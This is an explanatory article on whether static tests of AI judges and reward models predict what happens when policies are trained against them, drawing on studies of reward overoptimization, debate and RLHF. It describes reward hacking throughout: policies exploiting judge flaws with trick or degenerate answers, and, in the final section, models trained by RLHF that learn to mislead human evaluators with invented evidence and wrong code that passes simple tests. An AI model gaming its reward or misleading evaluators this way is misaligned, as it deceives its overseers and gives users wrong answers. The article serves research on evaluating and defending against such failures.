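# Do tests of AI judges on prompted models predict what happens when models are trained against those judges?

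## Testing a judge and training against it

Developers of language models need a way to tell good answers from bad ones. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but for many tasks, such as writing a sound research plan, no such check exists. For those tasks developers rely on the verdict of a judge, which can be a person or a model. Sometimes the judge is a human evaluator. Often it is a second language model instructed to mark answers right or wrong, or a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones.

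During training, the model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and the judge's verdicts on them become the policy's reward. The training algorithm changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make highly rewarded answers more likely. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward comes from a model of human preferences, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a language model gives the verdicts. Every judge makes mistakes, and a policy can get more reward by exploiting them than by doing the task better, which is called reward hacking.

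Before training a policy against a judge, researchers can test the judge by collecting answers and counting how often its verdicts match the ground truth (an independent record of which answers are correct). The result may not predict what happens during training, when the policy adapts to the judge.

### Two kinds of study

In an inference-only study, researchers prompt a model, show its output to a judge and record the verdict, without changing any model's weights. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a large study of this kind at Google DeepMind, with nine question-answering tasks, 128 questions from each and about five million model calls. They wanted to know which procedures would let a weak judge supervise a stronger model in training, and they acknowledged that judge accuracy was only a proxy for this. They had no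 direct evidence on training and thought it sensible to look at inference first. They also noted that the theory behind debate, one of their procedures, guarantees accurate supervision only after the models have finished training on the judge's signal, and prompted models have not started that training.

Researchers still study questions about training without training a model against the judge. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weak judge assigns better reward labels to a stronger model's answers when it also reads an argument about them, but does not train a policy on those labels.

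In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics against a smaller judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The problems had reference answers, but outside one comparison condition the researchers used them only to measure accuracy. They could therefore compare the policy's reward with its accuracy throughout the same run. When the policy answered alone, with no critic to attack its solutions, the reward kept climbing while accuracy peaked early and then fell, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper.

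Training studies are expensive, and a single run is weak evidence because results vary by chance between runs. For *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model against judges that penalise cheating and repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds. If tests on prompted models reliably predicted training results, researchers could avoid most of that work.

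### Selection, reinforcement learning and distance

Optimization against the judge means selecting outputs, or training a policy, to raise the judge's score. The simplest form is best-of-N, which draws N answers to the same question and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without changing the model's weights. With N = 1, the result is the original model. A larger N raises the score but moves the results further from what the original model would typically produce. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes this tradeoff. Best-of-N can only return answers that the original model wrote, which limits the drift in practice. If the model gives a certain answer once in a million tries, a hundred draws will almost never contain it.

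Reinforcement learning (RL) gets past that limit gradually. A typical algorithm samples a group of answers to a question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and adjusts the weights to make the above-average answers more likely. It then samples again from the updated policy, so after hundreds of steps an answer that was once rare can become the usual one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe best-of-N as a very local search around the starting policy, whereas each RL step modifies the policy produced by the previous step.

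Researchers measure how far a policy has moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To compute it, they sample answers from the optimized policy, divide each answer's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. A divergence of zero means that the policy hasn't changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and if every sampled answer has become 100 times as likely, the divergence is 4.6 nats. For best-of-N, researchers usually use the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 6 nats for 1,000 draws and 10 for 60,000. However, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* shows, with a model that has only two possible answers, that the true value can be arbitrarily far from the formula's.

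RLHF commonly maximises the reward minus a penalty for KL divergence, which keeps the policy close to the model it started from. Lambert gives the standard account in *Lecture 10* of a course on RLHF. However, KL distances do not compare well across methods. Gao and colleagues found that RL produces far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement.

### An invented judge

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy answers 60% of questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of those answers. Another 39% of the answers are wrong in ordinary ways, and the judge rejects 90% of them. The last 1% are wrong answers of one particular kind, perhaps ones that contain a certain phrase. The judge always gives these trick answers its top score, which no other answer gets.

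Static accuracy is how often a judge is right on a fixed set of answers produced before any optimization against it. In this example it is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.39 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891, or 89.1%. A judge without the flaw, which also rejected 90% of the trick answers, would reach 90.0%. On a test of 1,000 answers, chance moves the result by about a percentage point, so the test could not reliably distinguish the two judges.

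When the judge selects the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N), it returns a trick answer if at least one of the N is a trick, which has probability 1 − 0.99^N. To calculate the share of correct answers as well, suppose the judge gives all other answers one of two scores, a higher one if it accepts the answer and a lower one if it rejects it, and breaks ties at random.

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance that the pick is a trick answer | Chance that the pick is correct | Static accuracy on the original answers |
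|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 60% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 88% | 89.1% |
| 16 | 15% | 79% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 34% | 89.1% |

A little selection helps a great deal because this judge is good at rejecting ordinary mistakes, but a lot of selection is worse than none. Training can go further than selection, because the policy that earns the most reward writes only trick answers. RL can therefore push their share towards 100% and the share of correct answers towards zero. A policy that writes only trick answers could be just 4.6 nats from its starting point. Static accuracy stays at 89.1% throughout, since neither the judge nor the original set of answers has changed. Repeating the test on the final policy's answers would give a figure near 0%.

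The collapse depends on the judge giving trick answers its top score. If it scored them the same as every other answer it accepts, best-of-N would return them less than 2% of the time, however many answers it drew. Accuracy measures only how many errors the judge makes, but under optimization it matters where those errors fall in the judge's ranking of answers.

Something similar happens with real models, though less clearly. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used RL to train small policies on school mathematics problems, with frozen language models as judges. In one pairing, the judge accepted 57% of the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems before training and 91% after 150 steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 25%. When Wang rewarded the same policy for correct answers instead, 32% of its answers were correct at the end of training, so the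 loss seems to come from the judge rather than the training recipe.

In this case the policy exploited a common error rather than a rare trick. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, was already 27% at the start, and it rose to 86% as the policy learned to write fluent wrong solutions. The judge's weights stayed fixed, so the increase came from the change in the answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the general point that a reward model scores whatever the current policy writes during RLHF, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs may mislead.

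### Debate, and which accuracy to measure

Much of the evidence on these questions concerns debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models on questions too hard for the judge to settle unaided. Two models see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and each model earns reward only by winning. The hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the consultant the wrong answer to defend half the time. They meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which people cannot tell true outputs from false ones and so train a model only to sound truthful. Recent training studies tend to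 use a form of debate in which a proposer gives an answer and a critic argues against it.

These procedures produce two kinds of results. Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. Proposal accuracy is the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, regardless of the judge's verdict. When researchers assign the sides, as Michael and colleagues did, only judge accuracy is meaningful, because the debaters do not choose their answers.

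Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, argues that a proposer's answers can become more accurate without the judge becoming more accurate, so long as the judge's verdicts are informative on average. For example, suppose that 80% of a proposer's answers are correct, but a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is then 42%, worse than a coin flip. Yet a correct answer receives three times as much reward, on average, as a wrong one, so training still pushes the proposer towards correct answers.

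A judge's accuracy can also overstate how well it judges. A judge that accepts everything is right as often as the proposer is, so its accuracy rises whenever the proposer improves, even though its verdicts carry no information. Partly for this reason, Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge in their 2026 experiments with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four combinations of verdict and truth and shifts less than accuracy when the mix of right and wrong answers changes.

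The right measure depends on which parts of the system people use after training. Irving and colleagues noted that trained debaters need not debate at all, since the system can stop once it has stated its answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the proposer's first answer at deployment and discard the critic. Users of such a system see only the answer, so proposal accuracy is the result to care about, and the judge's errors matter through what the policy learned from them. If developers instead run whole debates in deployment to catch bad behaviour, the judge's errors also matter directly, because its verdict decides what gets through.

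### Five things a study might predict

An inference-only study might be used to predict the level of accuracy after training, the direction of change, the ranking of judges or procedures, which failure appears, or when it appears. A study can predict one of these well and be useless for another, so asking whether such studies "predict" training is too broad.

The level is the hardest to predict because it requires a number. Gao and colleagues predicted one for best-of-N, where a formula they chose from results with up to 1,000 draws also fit results with 60,000. But they had results from optimization to work from, which a static test doesn't provide. In the invented example, nobody could work out the 34% from the 89.1% without knowing that trick answers exist, how often they occur and how the judge scores them.

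For many decisions, it is enough to know whether judge accuracy will rise or fall. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judge accuracy rose by four percentage points after debate training, with no such upward trend for consultancy. Michael and colleagues had already seen a hint of this contrast without any training. When they compared human debaters with the less skilled GPT-4, more skill went with better judging in debate and worse judging in consultancy. The direction can change as optimization continues, so a forecast also needs to include how much optimization it covers. In the table above, accuracy rises from 60% to 88% and then falls to 34%.

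A developer choosing between two judges only needs to know which is better, but their ranking can reverse as the number of draws increases. Suppose the invented judge is compared with a second one that gives the right verdict 85% of the time on every kind of answer, including trick answers. The second judge scores four points lower on the static test, and its picks are still slightly worse with two, three or four draws. With five draws its picks are slightly better, and with a hundred they are correct 89% of the time, compared with 34% for the first judge.

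Published results on real judges are mixed. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, finds that its scores strongly predict best-of-N results, but that results under RLHF also depend on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model lineage. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites work in which reward models' accuracy at ranking pairs of answers often correlates poorly with performance after RLHF. Wong and colleagues also found that a judge's accuracy before training was a poor indicator of how well it did during training.

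People concerned with safety may care less about an average than about which bad behaviors the policy will learn. Static probes can help identify these. Researchers give the judge a degenerate response, such as a lone opening brace or the bare words "Thought process:", and see whether it passes as correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, note that such a probe shows what the judge accepts but not how often the policy writes it. Their forecast therefore multiplies the judge's acceptance rate by the rate at which the policy writes the response. Training cannot reinforce a response that the policy never writes, because that response never earns a reward.

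Timing is even harder to predict. Suppose that trick answers made up one in a million of the invented policy's outputs, not one in a hundred. The judge's static accuracy would hardly change. With 256 answers drawn per step, as in Lyu and colleagues' runs, a trick answer would at first appear about once every 3,900 steps, and their runs lasted 300 steps. The start of a failure also doesn't determine how bad it gets. Wang separately measured when the judge's errors took off and the level at which they settled. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, the errors settled at a lower level when the judge had been better at separating right answers from wrong ones before training. It remained unclear what determines when the errors take off, and a blind test on three new judges, with predictors fixed before training began, was inconclusive.

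## Reward models: accuracy tests, best-of-N selection and RLHF

The standard measurements of optimization against a judge come from a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, which tested how hard a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Developers had often seen this decline, but measuring it with human judges was too expensive because the effects are small and each point on a curve needs many new human comparisons.

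The researchers therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They treated its scores as the ground truth and called it the gold reward model. In each pair of answers written by the policy, the one with the higher gold score always counted as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, with best-of-N or RL, and used the gold model only to measure the results. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

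### Two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Writing R for the gain in gold score, they found that these formulas fit the results:

- Best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- RL: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b differ for each method and each proxy. In the best-of-N formula, a sets how fast the answers improve at first, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel that improvement. The gain peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b), and falls back to zero at twice that distance. For illustration, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 draws. It reaches zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, after about 24 million draws.

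For RL, the gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The RL formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods, and the constant a hardly changed under RL. The researchers could therefore predict the peak gold score for a proxy of a given size. They attributed the fall in gold score to the proxy's failures on answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, a proxy that has only seen long answers beat short ones may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Simple random noise in the proxy's scores could not explain the fall, because it would make the gold score rise more slowly than expected but never make it drop.

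Gao and colleagues also tried something close to a static test. They guessed that two proxies with the same loss (a measure of prediction error) on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of model size and amount of training data. Best-of-1,000 results weakly supported this. But the test had two advantages that a public benchmark lacks, because the held-out answers came from the same policy that the researchers went on to optimize, and the experiment's own gold model labelled them.

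The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started with a higher gold score.

### How far best-of-N can reach

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N, ln N − (N − 1)/N, can be derived from how answers rank by score. Each answer that a policy might give to a question has a rank u, the chance that a random draw from the policy scores lower. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), so best-of-N multiplies the original probability of an answer by that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over the selected answers, which is ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is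 −1/N, which gives the formula.

The formula gives 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. A hundred times as many draws adds only 4.5 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws per question.

The calculation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence for a model with finitely many possible answers and no tied scores between different answers. The formula is nearly exact when N² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. A long essay easily meets that condition, but a choice between two equally likely answers does not, and its true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.7 nats). *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models,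 including those with continuous outputs.

The factor N·u^(N−1) is never larger than N, so best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the starting policy. RL has no such limit, and in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Best-of-N is therefore a reasonable way to look for flaws that the starting policy already exploits fairly often, but a poor way to look for rare ones.

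KL distance is a poor basis for comparing best-of-N with RL, partly because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy score or the gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. RL at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to get the same real improvement, but later reached a higher gold peak. Someone comparing a best-of-N study with an RL run should therefore match them by proxy score, not KL.

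In these experiments, a KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on the training settings.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in models trained for legal reasoning, and finds that the policy had switched to a different kind of output rather than simply losing ability. There is also a mathematical reason for the shape of the early rise. Close to the starting policy, the best-of-N formula reduces to a·d, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) derives an upper limit on true improvement that grows in the same way.

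Gao and colleagues found that training proxies on more comparisons gave better gold scores, and that below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance, but the constants did not follow a simple trend as training data increased. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supplied a rule for the effect of training data in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-N with up to 8,192 draws and recorded the highest gold score.

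In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More optimization helps until it has used all the information in the proxy. After that, only more data can raise the maximum gain, and it does so slowly. In the simplest form of the rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum by about 40%. Developers can also use the rule to decide how much optimization their data can support, since the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

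The data fit this rule closely. For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 57.1% for a linear function of the number of comparisons. But a rule without the square root explained 99.0%, so this experiment can't establish the exact form. Aouad and colleagues also tested an idealised version of RL by reweighting the answers they had already drawn according to their proxy scores. This test leaves out answers that the starting policy did not generate, and the researchers name training a policy as a next step.

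None of these experiments measures what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a gold model can't capture the difference between what a person labels as better and what that person intends. They also noted that reward models may share errors, so a synthetic experiment could give different results from one with people. Their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, so they advised caution about extending the curves to more capable models.

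### Does a benchmark pick the right reward model?

Developers who need a reward model usually choose a published one, mainly by its benchmark scores. *RewardBench 2*, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the more careful benchmarks. It contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which lowers the risk that they were in a reward model's training data. In most domains the reward model must score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model at publication scored 84%.

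To see whether the scores were useful, the researchers used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote all the answers. Benchmark scores predicted best-of-16 performance well, with a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

The researchers then trained the same policy with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common RL algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 across nine tests. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores gave poorer results, so the benchmark could be used to rule them out. But among reward models that suited the policy, those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same final performance, close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained directly on preference data.

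Reward models that were mismatched with the policy did much worse, including some with top benchmark scores. The largest drop came when the reward model and the policy started from different models, which could be closely related. Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same base model, yet a reward model built from the Llama version worked poorly for training the Tulu policy. Performance also fell when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts from the one used in PPO. The researchers therefore recommend applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished reward model.

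The contrast between 0.87 and the flat PPO results probably has more than one cause. Choosing the best of 16 answers is mild optimization, at most 1.8 nats by the formula above. Also, only PPO changes the policy that writes the answers. The comparison may understate the problem, because the researchers reported the best intermediate checkpoint (a saved state of the policy) for each PPO run, so the results would not show any later decline.

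*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found a similar pattern with larger reward models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. Scores on the original RewardBench were a useful guide overall, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy after RLHF. How easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. The policy trained against the 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter model, and the resulting policy did best on a chat benchmark that corrects for style.

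### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* identifies another reason, besides exploitation, that accuracy can mislead. A reward model may rank every answer correctly and still give the policy almost nothing to learn from.

Accuracy here means the share of answer pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, regardless of how far apart the scores are. The paper's second quantity, reward variance, measures how spread out the scores are. For a given question, it is the average squared difference between the reward of an answer that the policy writes and the policy's average reward. Because it depends on which answers the policy writes, the same reward model can have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

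We can see why variance matters in a policy that has a separate adjustable number for each possible answer. A softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities, so raising an answer's number makes that answer more likely. If the developer trains only on the reward, without a KL penalty, each number changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward. When all the likely answers earn nearly the same reward, these differences are tiny for them, so their numbers change slowly. An unlikely answer may earn a very different reward, but its number also changes slowly because its probability is low. Researchers call the objective flat when all the numbers change this slowly.

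The invented example below lists four possible answers to a question from best to worst. Both reward models use the full range from 0 to 1. The policy almost never writes the gibberish answer, so the calculation omits it.

| Answer | Policy's probability | Reward from the accurate model | Reward from the rough model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong, but with a useful step | 40% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
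| Wrong throughout | 40% | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The accurate model orders all six pairs correctly, while the rough model gets two wrong (67% accuracy). The policy's average reward is 0.988 under the accurate model, so the number for the correct answer grows at a rate of 0.20 × 0.012 = 0.0024. Under the rough model the average is 0.40 and the rate is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12, so the policy at first learns the correct answer 50 times as fast. The reward variance is 0.14 under the rough model and 0.000056 under the accurate one. Multiplying the accurate model's rewards by a constant would not be a fair remedy, since they already span the whole scale. Nearly all of that span separates gibberish from everything else.

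The paper's first theorem rules out a quick recovery from a slow start. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward used in training. It covers any language model that chooses its words through a softmax, but it assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from samples. It also assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps.

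Two further theorems compare reward models under the stronger assumption that the policy is tabular, with a separate parameter for every possible answer to every question, as in the example. Learning about one answer then reveals nothing about similar ones, which is unrealistic for a neural network. Under these conditions, for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress arbitrarily slow, and a nearly always wrong one that makes it fast. There are also pairs of reward models where each works better for a different group of starting policies. The theorems show that such cases exist, but not how common they are among the reward models people use.

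The researchers therefore ran experiments with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong existing reward model as the ground truth. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy itself and from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the ground-truth reward model's scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate and had a variance of 0.11, while the five trained models had variances from 0.31 to 0.63.

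Over six passes through the training prompts, training against the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate ones. After the first pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlations are partly due to the experiment's design, which deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward model that would perform badly. During the first couple of passes, one of the trained reward models worked better than the ground truth, whose variance was only 0.26.

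This advantage applies mainly to short training runs. With longer training, the true reward under an imperfect model levels off sooner and may start to fall. In the example above, the rough model is harmless in the long run only because it still gives the correct answer its highest score. If a wrong answer had that score, high variance would move the policy to the wrong answer faster. Tests of four public reward models on several policies showed a mild version of this. The model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate for the true reward to follow. No single reward model was best for every policy.

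The argument also helps to explain why *RewardBench 2* predicts best-of-N so much better than PPO. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The selected answer is the same whether it wins by 0.01 or by 0.5, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The usual RL algorithms also use the size of the differences between scores. Experiments with GRPO in the paper that makes this argument also agreed with its theory, even though GRPO, like some other RL algorithms, divides the rewards in each group of answers by their spread, which might seem to remove the problem.

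### Newer tests of the link

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, by several of the same researchers, shows that some reward model mistakes speed up learning. Suppose a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely writes an excellent one. An accurate reward model gives the mediocre answer a fairly good score, so the policy moves towards it first and can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score moves the policy straight to the excellent one. The rough model in the table makes this kind of error when it gives no reward for a useful step.

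The same thing can happen without a learned reward model. In one experiment, a model had to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. When each constraint earned half the reward and one was much easier than the other, the model sometimes learned only the easy one. Rewarding only responses that met both constraints could teach the model both.

The researchers therefore changed the accuracy test so that a wrong ranking no longer counted as an error if the reward model had scored all the worse answers below the policy's average, because training would push the policy away from those answers anyway. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some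 settings. It left most of the outcome unexplained even though it was based on a theory of how RL works and computed on the relevant prompts and policy.

Another approach is to check a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts. This is possible with generative reward models, which are language models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

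The two judges' explanations had differed before training began. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge might correctly prefer a sympathetic reply, but only because it contains bullet points. A policy trained against that judge can then earn more reward by adding bullet points. When Lai and colleagues counted a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched, the score's correlation with the trained policies' performance was 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

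Those are the strongest correlations with RLHF results in any of these studies, but they come from a handful of judges, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to give reasons that matched reference explanations. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote those explanations and judged which reasons matched them. One comparison within the study may be more informative than the correlations. Training an 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct verdicts raised its accuracy on *RewardBench 2* from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained against it averaged 57.6 on independent tests, slightly below the 58.1 with the judge that hadn't had this training.

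*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores track both best-of-N and PPO results more closely than other benchmarks' scores do. Static tests may therefore predict these results better when they match the reward model's intended use.

A more accurate judge can also produce a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two ways of training judges of creative writing. "Thinking" judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and "answer-only" judges gave the verdict at once. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the thinking judges agreed more often with a gold judge on pairs of human-written stories. In seven of eight matched comparisons, however, training against the answer-only judge produced the policy that the gold judge rated higher at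 its peak. Partly trained thinking judges could also give better results than more accurate versions from later in their training.

Low reward variance can't easily explain this reversal, because the training method, online DPO, uses only the judge's choice between two answers, not how strongly the judge prefers it. The method repeatedly draws two answers from the current policy and makes the preferred one more likely. A more likely explanation is which pairs the judges got wrong once the policy had begun to change, though the researchers did not measure this directly.

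The result is harder to interpret because the gold judge was itself an answer-only model, trained by the same method as the judges that did better, and may have shared some of their preferences. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but nobody checked its verdicts on the trained policies' stories against human opinion. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

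Even among thinking judges, which judge produced the better policy depended on when the policies were compared. Training raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on the gold judge's labels from 60% to 83%. The policy trained with this more accurate judge was the better one at its peak, with a rating of 803 on a scale like the one used for chess players. By step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the policy trained with the original judge stood at 542.

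## Human evaluators before and after models are trained on their approval

Gao and colleagues used a gold model in place of people because human verdicts were too expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid for about 150 hours of human evaluation. They asked people to judge a policy's answers from before and after RLHF, without saying which were which, and compared the verdicts with the ground truth.

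### Two tasks and three training rewards

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read). The policy, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argued for its choice. In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. The problems had 34 unit tests (small automatic checks) on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

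The researchers trained the policies against cheaper, automated substitutes for people's verdicts. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was task-specific and trained on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other was general and trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies to their own prompts. For programming, a pilot study showed that people usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest APPS tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

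For the questions, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers sampled 250 questions per task, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

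The policies gave correct answers about as often after training as before, but people approved of them more.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 57.1% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 59.2% → 51.8% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
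| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 68.7% → 54.3% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increases can't come from a change in which questions it failed. After the policy was trained with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators were less accurate than random guessing.

If we assume that the share of correct answers stayed exactly the same, we can use the changes in approval and error rates to work out which kinds of error increased. Approving more wrong answers raises both rates, while rejecting more correct answers raises the error rate but lowers approval. In the programming task, both rates rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the new errors came from people approving wrong programs. With the task-specific reward model, errors rose by 15.6 points and approval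 by only 6.0, so about 10.8 points of the increase in errors must have come from approving wrong answers and 4.8 from rejecting correct ones.

A developer who tested the evaluators only on the starting policy would have badly underestimated how many wrong answers they would accept after training. People accepted more wrong answers on the questions than in programming both before and after training, so the ranking of the tasks stayed the same. But two tasks are too few to say whether rankings usually do.

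The evaluators seemed to be as careful as before. In programming they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's answers (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the reward, made more errors after the policy was trained, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

The evaluators' written comments help to explain what changed. The question-answering policy already invented evidence before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the policy sometimes argued for one answer and then the other. After training, its evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training. Afterwards, some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the programming policy had never seen them. The code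 also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on testing.

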